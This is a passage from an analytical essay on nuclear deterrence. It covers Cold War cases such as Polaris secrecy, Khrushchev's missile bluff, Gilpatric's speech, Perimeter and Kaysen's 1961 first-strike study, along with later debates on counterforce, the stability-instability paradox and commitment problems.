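However, publicity can endanger a weapon that survives by hiding. Suppose one warhead can disable any submarine within 3 nautical miles, an area of about 28 square nautical miles. An attacker who knows only that a submarine is somewhere in a million square nautical miles of ocean needs more than 35,000 warheads to cover the area. If the attacker can narrow its location to 100 square nautical miles, about four are enough.

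### Announcing the boats and hiding the patrols

The US Navy disclosed a good deal about Polaris but kept the patrol routes secret. It publicized the first submerged launch in July 1960, and in May 1962 the USS *Ethan Allen* fired a Polaris with a live nuclear warhead, which exploded over the Pacific. Anyone could learn the boats' names and ports, how many missiles each boat carried, and the missiles' approximate range. The Soviet Union could check some of this itself, because satellites can count submarines in shipyards and in port, and most of the boats missing from port are presumably at sea.

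Even the general area where missile submarines patrol does not need to be secret. Stefanick (2025) writes that Russia's missile submarines probably operate in the Barents and Kara Seas and around the Sea of Okhotsk, close enough to shore for Russian ships and aircraft to protect them. An attacker who knows this still has to search very large seas.

The announcements did prompt the Soviet Union to build helicopter-carrying ships to hunt Polaris submarines. The first, the *Moskva*, entered service in 1967. By then the US Navy had replaced the original missile, which had a range of 1,200 nautical miles, with versions that could fly up to 2,500. This gave the submarines several times as much ocean to hide in as they had when the Soviet Union began working on a countermeasure.

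Britain discloses less, but successive governments have stressed that the Royal Navy has kept at least one missile submarine at sea at all times since 1969. The claim matters because the fleet has only four boats, and a rival might otherwise hope to find them all in port. In 1998 the government added that the boat on patrol carried no more than 48 warheads and would need days' notice to fire, and in 2010 it lowered the limit to 40. In 2021 it stopped publishing operational numbers of warheads and missiles, arguing that ambiguity complicates a potential aggressor's calculations, but it still says that a boat is always at sea. The public also knows that each prime minister writes the submarine commanders a sealed letter with orders to follow if an attack has destroyed the British government, though only the prime minister knows what the orders are.

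### The Soviet missile bluff

Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, tried to get the benefits of a retaliatory force before he had one. His son Sergei, a missile engineer, described the attempt in *The Cold War Through the Looking Glass* (Khrushchev 1999). In 1955 President Eisenhower proposed "Open Skies", under which each side could fly over the other's territory to guard against surprise attack. Khrushchev refused because he feared that the flights would reveal how weak the Soviet Union was, and that the Americans might then launch a preventive strike.

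Nikita Khrushchev chose to exaggerate instead. During the Suez crisis of November 1956 he threatened Britain and France, although the Soviet missiles that could in theory have reached London and Paris were not yet on combat duty. Both countries soon agreed to a ceasefire. His son Sergei believes the warning worked. The historians Aleksandr Fursenko and Timothy Naftali, who used Soviet leadership records, attribute the ceasefire to American pressure, according to *Nikita Khrushchev's Hard Bargains*, the New York Sun's review of their book. Either way, Khrushchev was convinced that his bluff had succeeded.

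In August 1957 the Soviet Union successfully tested an intercontinental missile, and that autumn the same type of rocket launched Sputnik. Khrushchev then boasted that his country was producing missiles "like sausages". His son asked how he could say that when the country had no more than half a dozen. Khrushchev replied that he was not planning to start a war, so the number did not matter as long as the Americans believed he could hit back hard.

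American analysts believed in the missiles but saw a different purpose for them. The journalist Fred Kaplan told a panel recorded in the JFK Library's *50th Anniversary of the Missile Gap Controversy* that in 1957 they expected the Soviet Union to have several hundred by 1961. The United States would still be relying mainly on bombers, and a government commission warned that the Soviet Union might be able to destroy most of them in a surprise attack. Khrushchev had wanted to look able to retaliate, but a large missile force facing parked bombers looked like a force for striking first. In the terms of the formula, he made attacking him worse for the Americans but also lowered S, the value to them of waiting and being struck.

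Naftali said on the same panel that Khrushchev did not understand that the bluff was encouraging the Americans to make the balance worse for him. The United States then built 1,000 Minuteman missiles. The bluff cannot fully explain that number, since Kaplan dates the discovery that there was no gap to about March 1961 and the Air Force kept asking for more missiles afterward. According to Naftali, when President Kennedy asked why the country needed so many, the answer was political. Nobody wanted to be responsible if the Soviet Union began a crash program and pulled ahead.

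A bluff of this kind lasts only until the rival can see the actual force. Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the West, reported that Khrushchev was bluffing. Officials could dismiss one agent as a liar or a double agent, but photographs from the Corona satellites were hard to dismiss. In 1961 the Soviet Union had four intercontinental missiles according to Kaplan, or six according to Sergei Khrushchev.

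### What Gilpatric told Moscow

Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy secretary of defense, announced the American finding on 21 October 1961, in a speech to business leaders at Hot Springs, Virginia. The Soviet Union had been threatening to end Western rights of access to West Berlin. Time's *Our Real Strength* printed long extracts from the speech. Gilpatric said that the United States had 600 heavy bombers and tens of thousands of nuclear delivery vehicles, and that its forces were "so deployed and protected that a sneak attack could not effectively disarm us". He said that the forces left after a Soviet surprise attack would be at least as destructive as everything the Soviet Union could launch in a first strike. He also said that the United States was hardening, hiding and moving more of its weapons, and had sped up deliveries of Polaris submarines.

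Part of what Gilpatric said was the reassuring message that Schelling's theory recommends. But he also spoke of "the hard facts of United States nuclear superiority", which let Moscow know that its bluff had failed. Soviet leaders now had to assume that the Americans knew how few Soviet missiles could hit back after an American attack. That gave them reason to raise their estimate of p, the chance that the other side would strike.

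There is little evidence that the speech calmed Khrushchev. He dropped his deadline for a settlement on Berlin on 17 October, four days before Gilpatric spoke. The Berlin Wall, begun in August, had already solved his most urgent problem by stopping the flight of East Germans to the West. His defense minister, Rodion Malinovsky, replied to Gilpatric on 23 October that "The threat does not frighten us!", according to the military history site Weapons and Warfare. Within a week of the speech, Soviet and American tanks faced each other at a Berlin checkpoint, though both sides soon withdrew them.

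In the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Roswell Gilpatric, 1986* (1986), Gilpatric said his speech was meant to convince Moscow that the United States would face any threat over Berlin and to persuade NATO allies to strengthen their conventional forces. The only effect he could report was that the speech made his talks with the British, Italian and West German defense ministers easier.

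There is more evidence that the speech helped bring about the Cuban missile crisis. Naftali argues that Khrushchev's whole security strategy in 1961 assumed that the Americans would not find out how little he had. After they said publicly that they knew, he told the Soviet leadership that war was now possible, and decided to keep the United States off balance by pressing it around the world. On 8 January 1962 (the New York Sun's review gives 1961, apparently by mistake) he told his colleagues to increase the pressure, but "don't pour the last drop to make the cup overflow". Later that year he sent missiles to Cuba. He planned to send 40, twice as many as could then reach America from the Soviet Union. Daniel Ellsberg, who helped draft the speech, later accepted some of the blame for what followed (Ellsberg (2022), in *The Roswell Gilpatric Speech, 1961*).

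Other explanations for Khrushchev's decision to put missiles in Cuba do not depend on Gilpatric's speech. Air & Space Forces Magazine describes Khrushchev's belief that Kennedy was weak as fundamental to the decision. He had formed that belief after the failed American-backed invasion of Cuba at the Bay of Pigs and the Vienna summit, both in 1961. Sergei Khrushchev says his father wanted to protect Cuba from another invasion. Even if Gilpatric had said nothing, the Soviet Union would have had few missiles in 1962, so Khrushchev would still have had a reason to find a quick remedy.

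The speech was probably one cause among several. It exposed the weakness behind Khrushchev's bluff in front of his allies and rivals. Naftali points out that the Kennedy brothers had a private channel to Khrushchev, but in the records of the administration's discussions, nobody suggested using it for this message. He thinks it is impossible to know whether a private warning would have changed events in 1962. It would at least have let Khrushchev back down without doing so publicly.

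### Publishing how much is enough

McNamara went further than Gilpatric and published a standard for how much retaliation the United States needed. In his annual statements to Congress, he called it "assured destruction", meaning the damage that American forces must be able to do even after a surprise attack. In 1965 he set it at a quarter to a third of the Soviet population and about two thirds of Soviet industry. By 1968 he had lowered it to a fifth to a quarter of the population and half of industry.

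The 1968 statement estimated that 400 one-megaton warheads reaching their targets would kill about 30 per cent of the Soviet population and destroy about 76 per cent of industry. With 800 warheads, those figures would rise only to 39 and 77 per cent. Soviet planners could work out from this that they would have to destroy nearly the entire American force to escape unacceptable damage, and Congress could see why McNamara refused to buy more missiles. Gilpatric recalled that the Air Force had at first wanted several thousand Minutemen and later 2,000.

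The figures had more effect on Congress than on Moscow. The Soviet Union did not treat them as a level at which both sides could stop building, and by 1970 it had more intercontinental missiles than the United States. It also had reason to doubt that the figures reflected American intentions, because American war plans still assigned many weapons to Soviet military targets.

### Treaty rules against hiding

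In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union made some of this openness an obligation. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and the interim agreement on offensive missiles, both signed that May, relied on "national technical means of verification", chiefly satellites. Each side promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or impede verification by deliberate concealment.

Under these rules, each side could count the other's submarines and launch tubes in the shipyard or in port, and a submarine could then submerge and keep its position secret without breaking the agreement. START, the arms reduction treaty signed in 1991, dealt with mobile land-based missiles in a similar way. Up to seven times a year, one side could ask the other to move the launchers at chosen bases into the open. The owner had 12 hours to comply and could hide the launchers again once satellites had photographed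 them. New START, which expired in February 2026, kept the ban on interference and concealment.

Khrushchev refused far less intrusive inspection in 1955. According to his son, he had changed his mind about secrecy by 1963, when the Soviet Union had several dozen new intercontinental missiles. He thought these were enough to deter an attack and that everyone would benefit if the Americans knew about them. The effect of openness is hard to measure because governments tend to accept inspection after they have built a force worth showing. The calmer relations that sometimes follow may be due more to the force than to the inspection.

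### Perimeter, a retaliatory system kept secret

The Soviet Union did not follow this reasoning with Perimeter, a semi-automatic system for transmitting an order to retaliate after an attack had killed the leadership. It went on duty in 1985, and Soviet leaders could switch it on in a crisis. If its sensors then detected nuclear explosions on Soviet territory and it lost contact with the General Staff, authority to launch would pass to a few officers in a deep bunker, who would decide whether to retaliate. If they gave the order, special rockets would launch and radio it to the surviving missiles.

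The Soviet government never announced Perimeter, its semi-automatic system for launching a retaliatory nuclear strike. The American analyst Bruce Blair described it in the *New York Times* in October 1993, almost two years after the Soviet Union dissolved.

Even a secret system could make war less likely by making its owners more willing to wait. Valery Yarynich, a Soviet colonel who had worked on Perimeter, later argued that it relieved leaders of the pressure to launch on a warning that might be false, because they knew that retaliation would follow even if they waited and were killed. But a secret system gave the United States no added reason for restraint. In the earlier example, doubt about the victim's command system lowered the attacker's threshold to 0.71. Secretly fixing the weakness in that system would have left the threshold there.

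Soviet leaders may have feared that the United States would find a way to disable Perimeter if it knew about it. That fear was plausible. Green and Long cite East German intelligence sources on CANOPY WING, an alleged American electronic warfare program of the early 1980s meant to interfere with Soviet command and control, including control of nuclear forces.

### When do states reveal a capability?

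Green and Long's theory explains why Washington would have kept CANOPY WING secret. They call a capability clandestine if an opponent who learns of it can make it useless by fixing the weakness it exploits. If its owner keeps it hidden, it deters nobody. If the owner only claims to have it, the opponent will probably not believe the claim. Demonstrating the capability is convincing but helps the opponent develop a countermeasure.

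Scholars had mostly assumed that states would keep clandestine military capabilities secret. Green and Long, in *Conceal or Reveal* (2020), argued that states in a long peacetime competition sometimes reveal them, depending on how unique the capability is and how easily the opponent can respond. Uniqueness matters because a state with other ways to do the same job can do without one of them. Long wrote in International Security's *Concealing and Revealing Clandestine Military Capabilities* (2021) that states are most willing to reveal capabilities they can replace and the opponent cannot soon counter, and least willing to reveal those that are irreplaceable and easy to counter. This could explain why the United States concealed its tracking of Soviet submarines in the 1960s but advertised it in the 1980s.

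After a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner in 1983, the United States released its intercepts of Soviet air defense radio to prove that Moscow was lying. The interception was useful but not unique, and changing the radio procedures would have been slow and expensive for the Soviet Union.

Green and Long wrote mainly about capabilities that exploit an opponent's weaknesses. A survivable force differs because most of it still works after the opponent learns about it, but the test of how quickly the opponent can respond still applies separately to each fact about the force.

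| Fact about the force | How soon a rival could exploit it | What governments have done |
|---|---|---|
| The submarines exist and their missiles work | Years, if ever | The United States tested missiles publicly |
| One boat is always at sea | It gives little to exploit | Britain announces it |
| Where that boat is now | Hours | Navies keep it secret |
| Where the silos are | Years, until missiles are accurate enough | Both superpowers let satellites see them |
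| How the order to retaliate gets through | Uncertain | The Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret |

Britain is more guarded than the United States partly because it relies on a single submarine on patrol. Losing that submarine might leave Britain with no deterrent at sea, while the United States would still have other submarines at sea after losing one, along with bombers and silo-based missiles.

The Soviet Union could perhaps have announced Perimeter and kept its workings secret. Holmes (2020), reviewing the article in *Article Review 145*, argues that a state can often show what a weapon can do while withholding the technical data. Green and Long give the example of American stealth aircraft in the 1980s. The United States let the Soviet Union learn that the aircraft were hard to detect, and apparently fed it false information about how they worked. As late as 1988 the CIA had no evidence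 of a Soviet system to counter them. Holmes adds that crews may use a weapon badly if extreme secrecy keeps them from practicing with it under realistic conditions.

The timing of a disclosure also affects its value. Long doubts that revealing a clandestine capability in a crisis is worth much, because the opponent can back down, repair the weakness and return to the dispute two years later. A survivable force has less of this problem because it keeps most of its value once it is known. But in a crisis, governments easily take news about nuclear forces as a threat, as Soviet leaders did with Gilpatric's speech. The United States had attached no demand to the first submerged Polaris launch, fifteen months before the speech.

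## Did secure retaliatory forces reduce the temptation to strike during the Cold War?

About six weeks before Gilpatric's speech, a White House memo outlined how the United States might destroy the small Soviet nuclear force in a surprise attack. Most Soviet weapons were still exposed in 1961, so the Berlin crisis that year gives some idea of how strong the temptation to strike first was before both sides had protected forces.

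### A small first strike for Berlin

The United States then had one plan for nuclear war, the Single Integrated Operational Plan, or SIOP-62. With 28 hours' notice, the United States would launch about 2,300 bombers and missiles carrying 3,400 weapons against the Soviet Union, Eastern Europe and China, whether or not China had joined the war. Unredacted's *U.S. War Plans Would Kill an Estimated 108 Million Soviets* (2011) puts the expected deaths in China at 104 million.

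Carl Kaysen, an economist on the National Security Council staff, doubted that an all-out nuclear attack was a sensible next step if the Soviets repelled three Western divisions on their way to Berlin. In *Strategic Air Planning and Berlin*, Kaysen (1961) instead proposed a first strike on only the Soviet weapons that could reach the United States. He had worked out a rough version of this plan with Henry Rowen, a Pentagon official.

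The plan had 88 aiming points: 46 home bases for Soviet bombers, 26 northern bases where those bombers would stop on the way to America, and two points at each of eight possible missile sites. Strikes on the northern bases could wait an hour, which left 62 points for the first wave. In 21 cases one bomber could hit two neighboring targets, so 41 bombers would be enough. Kaysen raised the number to 55 in case a quarter failed to arrive. The attacking bombers would fly low, cross the border at scattered places and drop all their bombs within 15 minutes.

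Kaysen expected this raid to kill fewer than a million Soviet citizens, and probably not many more than 500,000, whereas SIOP-62 would kill more than half the population. The United States would hold back most of its weapons and tell Khrushchev that Soviet cities were safe as long as he spared American ones.

The number of American deaths was much harder to estimate. Because so many Americans lived in New York and Chicago, even a few megatons reaching cities would kill between 5 and 13 million people. *Hope Springs Eternal* (Milne 2017) gives the study's full range as negligible losses to about 140 million dead, three quarters of the population. Kaysen warned that there might be more missile sites than the Americans knew of, that some bombers might be in the air or at other bases, and that missile submarines might be at sea. The first wave would also not attack the Soviet missiles aimed at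 Western Europe.

The United States would have used the plan to avoid losing a war that had begun on the ground, so the plan was neither preemptive nor preventive. In the threshold formula, such a defeat lowers W, the value of not striking. With the invented numbers used earlier for exposed forces, a fall in W from 0 to −10 lowers the threshold from 0.20 to zero, so striking is worthwhile even if the rival has no intention of attacking. With the numbers for submarines, the same fall leaves the threshold at 0.98.

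### Why Kennedy did not use it

The ground war over Berlin never came, and the records suggest that Kennedy would have been reluctant to use the plan if it had. According to *New Documents from the Kennedy Administration* (Burr, 2001), Kennedy received a summary on 19 September and met General Thomas Power, head of the Strategic Air Command, the next day. Power advised striking first if general war was inevitable and the United States had located the key Soviet weapons. Kennedy did not comment, but he wanted to know how fast the Soviets could launch their missiles. The answer was up to three hours on routine standby, but only five to ten minutes if the crews were on alert and had fueled the missiles.

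At a meeting on 10 October, Paul Nitze, an assistant secretary of defense, said the United States could "in some real sense be victorious" in a nuclear exchange. McNamara replied that neither side could be sure of winning by striking first. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs, Lyman Lemnitzer, defended SIOP-62 and did not take up Kaysen's alternative. Kennedy therefore had no plan for a small first strike, even if he had wanted to order one.

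Kaysen later told WGBH's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age* that the plan had been a "back of the envelope calculation" in which he had little confidence. He said that he and Rowen wanted to see what such a plan would look like and did not think carrying it out was a good idea. He conceded that making a plan can be a first step toward using it, but thought that having only an enormous plan might make an enormous strike more likely.

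The vulnerable Soviet force led U.S. officials to think seriously about striking first, as Wohlstetter and Schelling would have predicted. But the chance that a few Soviet weapons would survive was apparently enough to worry Kennedy and McNamara. This is closer to Brodie's view, that a good chance of retaliation deters, than to Wohlstetter's much stricter requirements.

Kaysen noted that American bombers recalled after a false alarm would need about eight hours before they could take off again. If the recall came as late as possible, more than half the force would be unavailable during that time. He feared that commanders who had launched the bombers would be unwilling to accept that an alarm was false, because recalling the bombers would leave the country weaker during a crisis.

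### From a possible victory to a stalemate

Over the next two years the Soviet Union added missiles, began putting some in hardened silos and sent more missile submarines to sea. American war studies became more pessimistic. The main ones came from the Net Evaluation Subcommittee, a small secret body that estimated the results of a nuclear war for the president. Milne lists the subcommittee's estimates alongside those from Kaysen's study.

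| Study | War it considered | American deaths (millions) | Soviet deaths (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subcommittee, 1961 | Soviet surprise attack in 1963 | 68–83 | 67 |
| Kaysen and others, 1961 | Small American first strike | negligible to 140 | 0.5–1 |
| Subcommittee, 1962 | Either side preempts in 1965 | 47–93 | 69–93 |
| Subcommittee, 1963 | Either side preempts in 1964–68 | 63–134 | 136–143 |

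In 1962 the subcommittee still thought the United States would come out ahead in both of the hypothetical wars it studied. In 1963 it found that neither country could avoid very severe damage, even by striking first. National Security Archive's *Studies by Once Top Secret Government Entity Portrayed Terrible Costs* (2014) describes the briefing on 12 September 1963, at which Kennedy concluded that the two countries had reached a "nuclear stalemate". He and McNamara took the report to mean that preemption was unacceptable and would still be unacceptable in 1968.

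This is some of the best evidence for the theory, because the same president received different advice about the same rival as its forces became harder to destroy. But the comparison is not clean, because the Berlin crisis had cooled by 1963 and the superpowers had just signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests. Before the forecasts changed, McNamara had already rejected the idea of winning a nuclear war. The American war plan also kept an option to preempt if there was clear warning of a Soviet attack.

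Historians disagree about whether some officials had been waiting for a better moment to strike first. The American Prospect's *U.S. Military Plan Nuclear First Strike 1963* (1994) argued that Air Force and CIA leaders told Kennedy in July 1961 about a window for a successful first strike in late 1963. The National Security Archive says the briefing covered a Soviet surprise attack and the American response, and that the article mistook a study for a war plan. Kaysen's memo and Power's advice are firmer evidence that people in government considered striking first.

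### Cuba in 1962 and the war scare of 1983

The United States still had a large nuclear advantage during the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, when the Soviet Union had at most a few dozen missiles on its own territory that could reach America. Kennedy's advisers spent days debating an air strike on the missiles in Cuba, and the Joint Chiefs favored one. The New York Review of Books notes that nobody knew exactly how many missile sites there were, and that any missiles left after a strike might be fired in response. General Maxwell Taylor, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told Kennedy that the military could destroy at most 90 per cent of the known missiles. Kennedy chose a naval blockade instead.

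McGeorge Bundy, his national security adviser, later explained why such odds were unattractive. He wrote that a decision that brought one hydrogen bomb down on one of a country's own cities would be "recognized in advance as a catastrophic blunder" (quoted in Boyd 2016, *Revealed Preference and the Minimum Requirements of Nuclear Deterrence*). If a leader thinks like Bundy, a force with a poor chance of surviving can still deter. But the appeal of an air strike and the military's support for one also show why exposed missiles are dangerous.

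By 1983 the Soviet Union had about 1,400 intercontinental missiles, most in hardened silos, and some 60 missile submarines. An American attack could not have come close to destroying them all, but Soviet leaders still feared one. In 1981 the KGB had begun a worldwide search for signs that the West was preparing a nuclear attack. The United States was about to put Pershing II missiles in West Germany, and Soviet leaders believed these could reach Moscow within minutes and kill them before they could respond.

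In November 1983 NATO held Able Archer, an exercise in which its commanders practiced releasing nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union put some nuclear-capable aircraft in East Germany and Poland on higher alert. In a secret 1990 report, the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board concluded that the United States might have unknowingly put relations with Moscow "on a hair trigger". The historian Simon Miles disagrees, arguing in *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020) that Soviet leaders did not think an attack was imminent and that the military response was limited.

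Even on the more alarming reading, the Soviet Union had little to gain by attacking first, because American submarines would have survived and retaliated. The scare therefore fits the claim that protected forces discourage preemption, but it also suggests that they do not stop leaders from being afraid. The Soviets mainly feared losing their leadership and its ability to give orders, and Perimeter, the system meant to address this, did not go on duty until 1985.

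A false alarm six weeks before the exercise gives more direct support to the theory. On 26 September, Soviet satellites showed five American missiles approaching. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, decided the system was wrong, partly because he did not think anyone would start a nuclear war with five missiles. That reasoning made sense because the Soviet force was large and well protected. Five warheads might have been a plausible first strike against the handful of missiles the Soviet Union had in 1961.

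### Why did both sides keep trying to escape?

Milne finds that secure retaliatory forces did not stop the superpowers from looking for ways to win or limit a nuclear war. In 1969 American planners expected at least 40 per cent of the population to die in an all-out war, whichever side struck first. President Nixon said the United States would never regain superiority. But in 1974 he approved a policy of smaller nuclear strikes, which his adviser Henry Kissinger hoped would stop a war before it became total. Kissinger had said the outcome might be worth the effort if the United States lost 5 million people and the Soviet Union 10 million. In 1983 President Reagan announced a program to build a defense against Soviet missiles.

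In *The Revolution that Failed*, Brendan Green disputes the idea that nuclear weapons ended serious military competition. He argues that American leaders competed because they thought the balance could change and that the United States was well placed to exploit such changes. The book's chapter *The Delicacy of the Nuclear Balance* (2020) returns to the six hurdles that Wohlstetter said a retaliatory force must clear. A government that is unsure its force will clear all six in ten years' time has a reason to keep building, and so does a rival that hopes to make one harder to clear.

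Spending on weapons, however, is not a reliable guide to what leaders believed. In December 1961, White House staff calculated that the benefit of adding missiles leveled off at around 450. McNamara found the argument persuasive but asked for about 950 because, he said, Congress would have "murdered" him for asking for fewer.

The record of competition is strong evidence against the claim that secure forces end arms races. It is weaker evidence against Schelling's claim, which is about whether a government gains by striking first with the forces that exist at the time. In 1970, Nixon could want a better nuclear force by 1980 and still see no sense in attacking. The two claims are connected, though, because a rival may see an effort to escape vulnerability as preparation for an attack. Soviet fear of the Pershing missiles is an example.

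### How well hidden were Soviet submarines?

The theory assumes that submarines at sea are nearly impossible to find. Austin Long and Brendan Green challenged this in *Stalking the Secure Second Strike* (2015), a study of American intelligence on Soviet submarines and mobile missiles. They concluded that second-strike forces had been far more vulnerable than most analysts believed.

The first Soviet submarines built to match Polaris were noisy, and their missiles had a short range, so they had to cross the Atlantic or Pacific to get within reach of American cities. On the way they passed lines of American microphones on the seabed, and American attack submarines could then follow them. In 1969 the USS *Lapon* trailed one for 47 days. The Soviets learned how exposed their submarines were partly from John Walker, an American naval officer who sold them secrets from the late 1960s until his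 arrest in 1985. They built quieter submarines whose longer-range missiles let them stay close to home, protected by the Soviet fleet.

The United States pursued Soviet missile submarines. Ford and Rosenberg (2005), in *The Naval Intelligence Underpinnings of Reagan's Maritime Strategy*, describe a plan for the 1980s that explicitly targeted them to put pressure on Moscow in a crisis or early in a war. Schelling, by contrast, had hoped that the problem of finding these submarines would have no solution. If the plan had worked, Soviet leaders fighting a conventional war would have gradually lost their safest nuclear weapons and had a growing reason to use the rest.

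An attacker could sink most of a country's missile submarines and still fall well short of disarming it. Suppose ten submarines are at sea and the attacker has a 90 per cent chance of finding and sinking each one. If those chances are independent, the chance of sinking all ten is only 35 per cent (0.9¹⁰). On average one submarine survives, and if each carries 16 missiles, that leaves 16 for retaliation.

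Long and Green's evidence therefore better supports the claim that people overestimated the Soviet submarine force than the claim that the United States could have escaped retaliation. The Soviet Union also had hundreds of missiles in silos that it could launch on warning, but this is the least reassuring kind of protection because it depends on a quick decision.

### Has better technology ended the stalemate?

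Keir Lieber and Daryl Press, also political scientists, argue that the larger change came after the Cold War. In 2006 they modeled an American surprise attack on Russia and found a good chance that it would destroy every Russian long-range missile, bomber and missile submarine. Boyd reports that they estimated the chance of destroying all 20 of China's silo-based missiles at well above 95 per cent.

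Lieber and Press's *The New Era of Counterforce* attributes the change to accurate weapons, which undercut hardening, and better sensors, which undercut concealment. They estimate that an American submarine-launched warhead had a 9 per cent chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and an 80 per cent chance by 2017. Under the formula given earlier for one warhead against one silo, that increase requires only a fourfold reduction in the warhead's typical miss distance, if its explosive power stays the same.

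If the attacker aims two of these warheads at each of 200 silos, and each warhead succeeds or fails independently, the number of silos expected to survive falls from about 166 to 8. The chance of destroying all 200 is still only about 1 in 3,500, though it rises to about 1 in 5 with three warheads per silo.

Lieber and Press accept that the belief in a stalemate was correct for the later decades of the Cold War, so their warning that protection can wear out is not evidence that it failed at the time. In *New Era or New Error*, Snyder, Pelopidas and colleagues (2019) object that Lieber and Press have no valid technical basis for extending their argument to American missile submarines. Stefanick expects missile submarines in general to remain reliable for at least another 20 years.

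Defenders of the theory also point out that, whatever percentage of silos a first strike is expected to destroy, a president who orders one risks several cities on untested plans, uncertain intelligence and thousands of people doing their jobs correctly the first time. In 1961 Kennedy had a calculation that gave a strike "a fair probability" of substantial success against a tiny force, and there is no sign that he was eager to rely on it. No leader since is known to have been more confident about striking a larger force.

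The weakness of this reply is that it relies on cautious leaders and crises that ended in time. General Power and the Joint Chiefs were more willing to take the risk than Kennedy was. Better counterforce also means that a leader who thinks war is inevitable can hope to save more lives by striking first, even if it never comes close to disarming the rival.

### Does safety make governments bolder?

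At the 1963 briefing that convinced Kennedy of the stalemate, General Leon Johnson, who directed the study, said that nuclear war was now impossible if rational men controlled governments. Secretary of State Dean Rusk warned that if both sides believed that neither would use nuclear weapons, one would be tempted to go too far.

The political scientist Glenn Snyder developed this idea two years later in *The Balance of Power and the Balance of Terror*. He argued that the more stable the nuclear balance, the less stable peace may be at lower levels of violence. This became known as the stability-instability paradox. A state that feels sure its rival will not start a nuclear war may think it safe to start a conventional one.

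Suppose a government would gain 5 points from seizing some territory and lose 100 if the fighting led to nuclear war. It attacks only if the chance of escalation is below 5/105, or about 4.8 per cent. If that chance is 10 per cent, the government does not attack. If secure forces reduce it to 3 per cent, the government attacks, which creates a 3 per cent risk of nuclear war. Making each crisis safer can therefore raise the total risk of nuclear war if it leads to enough additional crises.

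Snyder recognized that the opposite effect was also possible, because governments may avoid small wars for fear that they will grow. The Cold War offers some support for each view. Soviet pressure on Berlin was greatest between 1958 and 1962, when the Soviet force was weak, and eased once that force became secure, the opposite of what the paradox predicts. The Soviet Union did become more active in Africa in the 1970s and invaded Afghanistan in 1979, but the United States had not promised to defend those places.

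Kargil is the case that scholars argue about most. India and Pakistan both tested nuclear weapons in May 1998. In early 1999 Pakistani soldiers, whom their government described as local militants, crossed the line dividing Kashmir and occupied mountain posts that Indian troops had left for the winter. India drove most of them out in fighting that lasted from May to July and killed roughly a thousand people or more. India kept its forces on its side of the line throughout. Pakistan's prime minister agreed to withdraw after meeting President Clinton on 4 July.

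Pakistan attacked within a year of the tests, which appears to fit the paradox. Paul Kapur argues instead in *Dangerous Deterrent* (2007) that the danger of escalation emboldened Pakistan, because it would discourage India from a full-scale response and bring in foreign mediators. Pakistan was the weaker side, he argues, so India would have benefited if conventional wars were sure to stay conventional. The political scientist Sumit Ganguly puts more weight on India's restraint and argues that nuclear weapons helped keep the war small. Pakistani officers had considered similar operations before 1998, so the tests may not have been the main reason for this one.

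The 1999 Kargil conflict is only indirect evidence about survivable forces. Pakistan had few nuclear weapons at the time, and it is unclear whether they could have survived an Indian attack. If Kapur is right, Pakistan's boldness depended on the risk that the conflict would escalate out of control, and that risk is greater when weapons are vulnerable than when they are protected.

### Counting wars between nuclear-armed states

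A single Cold War is too little evidence to establish how much secure forces contributed to peace. If the risk of nuclear war were 1 per cent a year with exposed forces and 0.1 per cent with protected ones, the chance of avoiding nuclear war throughout the 28 years from 1964 to 1991 would be 75 per cent and 97 per cent respectively. Peace would be likely either way, so the fact that it lasted is only weak evidence about which risk was the real one. Peace may also have had other causes. The political scientist John Mueller argued in *The Essential Irrelevance of Nuclear Weapons* (1988) that memories of the Second World War, and general satisfaction with its results, would have kept the superpowers at peace anyway.

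Robert Rauchhaus's *Evaluating the Nuclear Peace Hypothesis* (2009) compared pairs of states year by year from 1885 to 2000, allowing for differences such as distance, alliances, trade and type of government. As Snyder's paradox predicts, pairs in which both states had nuclear weapons were far less likely to go to war than pairs in which neither did, but more likely to have lesser military clashes. Pairs in which only one state had nuclear weapons were more likely to go to war.

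Mark Bell and Nicholas Miller re-examined these results in *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict* (2015). They noted that the earlier estimate implied that two nuclear-armed states were about 2.7 million times less likely to fight a war. Estimates this extreme tend to appear when a group contains no wars, because standard methods then treat war as almost impossible. The result therefore depends heavily on whether Kargil counts as a war, which usually requires a thousand battle deaths. Using methods better suited to rare events, Bell and Miller found that pairs of nuclear-armed states were not significantly less likely to go to war, and no more or less likely to have smaller clashes. Pairs with one nuclear-armed state had more small clashes but not more wars.

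This does not mean that nuclear weapons have no effect. By 2000, all pairs of nuclear-armed states had a combined total of only about 700 years of experience, much of it between allies such as Britain and France. An average pair of states goes to war less than once in a thousand years, so even a powerful effect would be hard to detect. Both studies also classified states by whether they had nuclear weapons, not by how well those weapons were protected, so Pakistan in 1999 falls in the same category as the Soviet Union in 1983.

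## Do rivals attack early when they see protection being built?

A state like Pakistan in 1999 has nuclear weapons but may not yet be able to protect them. A survivable force takes years to build, and in the meantime a rival can still hope to destroy the weapons. If the rival can watch the work, it may conclude that an attack would probably succeed this year but probably fail in five years. This closing window gives the rival a motive for preventive war rather than preemption.

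### Why a promise does not help

War harms both sides, so both have a reason to settle. The growing state could promise never to use its new strength to demand more, and its rival could agree not to attack. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon explained that such a deal tends to fail because no authority above the states can enforce it, and the growing state will want better terms once it is stronger. Its rival knows this in advance, so the promise is not credible. Political scientists call this a commitment problem.

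Suppose two states divide something worth 1 point a year. Each values next year's points at 90 per cent of this year's, so holding all of it forever is worth 10 points. One state is growing stronger, with a 30 per cent chance of winning a war today and an 80 per cent chance from next year on. The winner takes everything, and each side loses 1 point by fighting.

If the declining state fights now, it can expect 0.7 × 10 − 1 = 6 points, and the growing state can expect 2. Both would do better with a permanent division that gave the declining state seven tenths of the prize, worth 7 points to it and 3 to its rival. But next year the declining state could expect only 1 point from fighting (0.2 × 10 − 1), so the growing state will then leave it only a tenth of the annual prize. Even if the growing state gives up all of this year's prize, peace is worth only 1.9 points to the declining state, so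 it attacks.

Fearon's general condition for an attack is

d·p₂ − p₁ > c(1 − d)²

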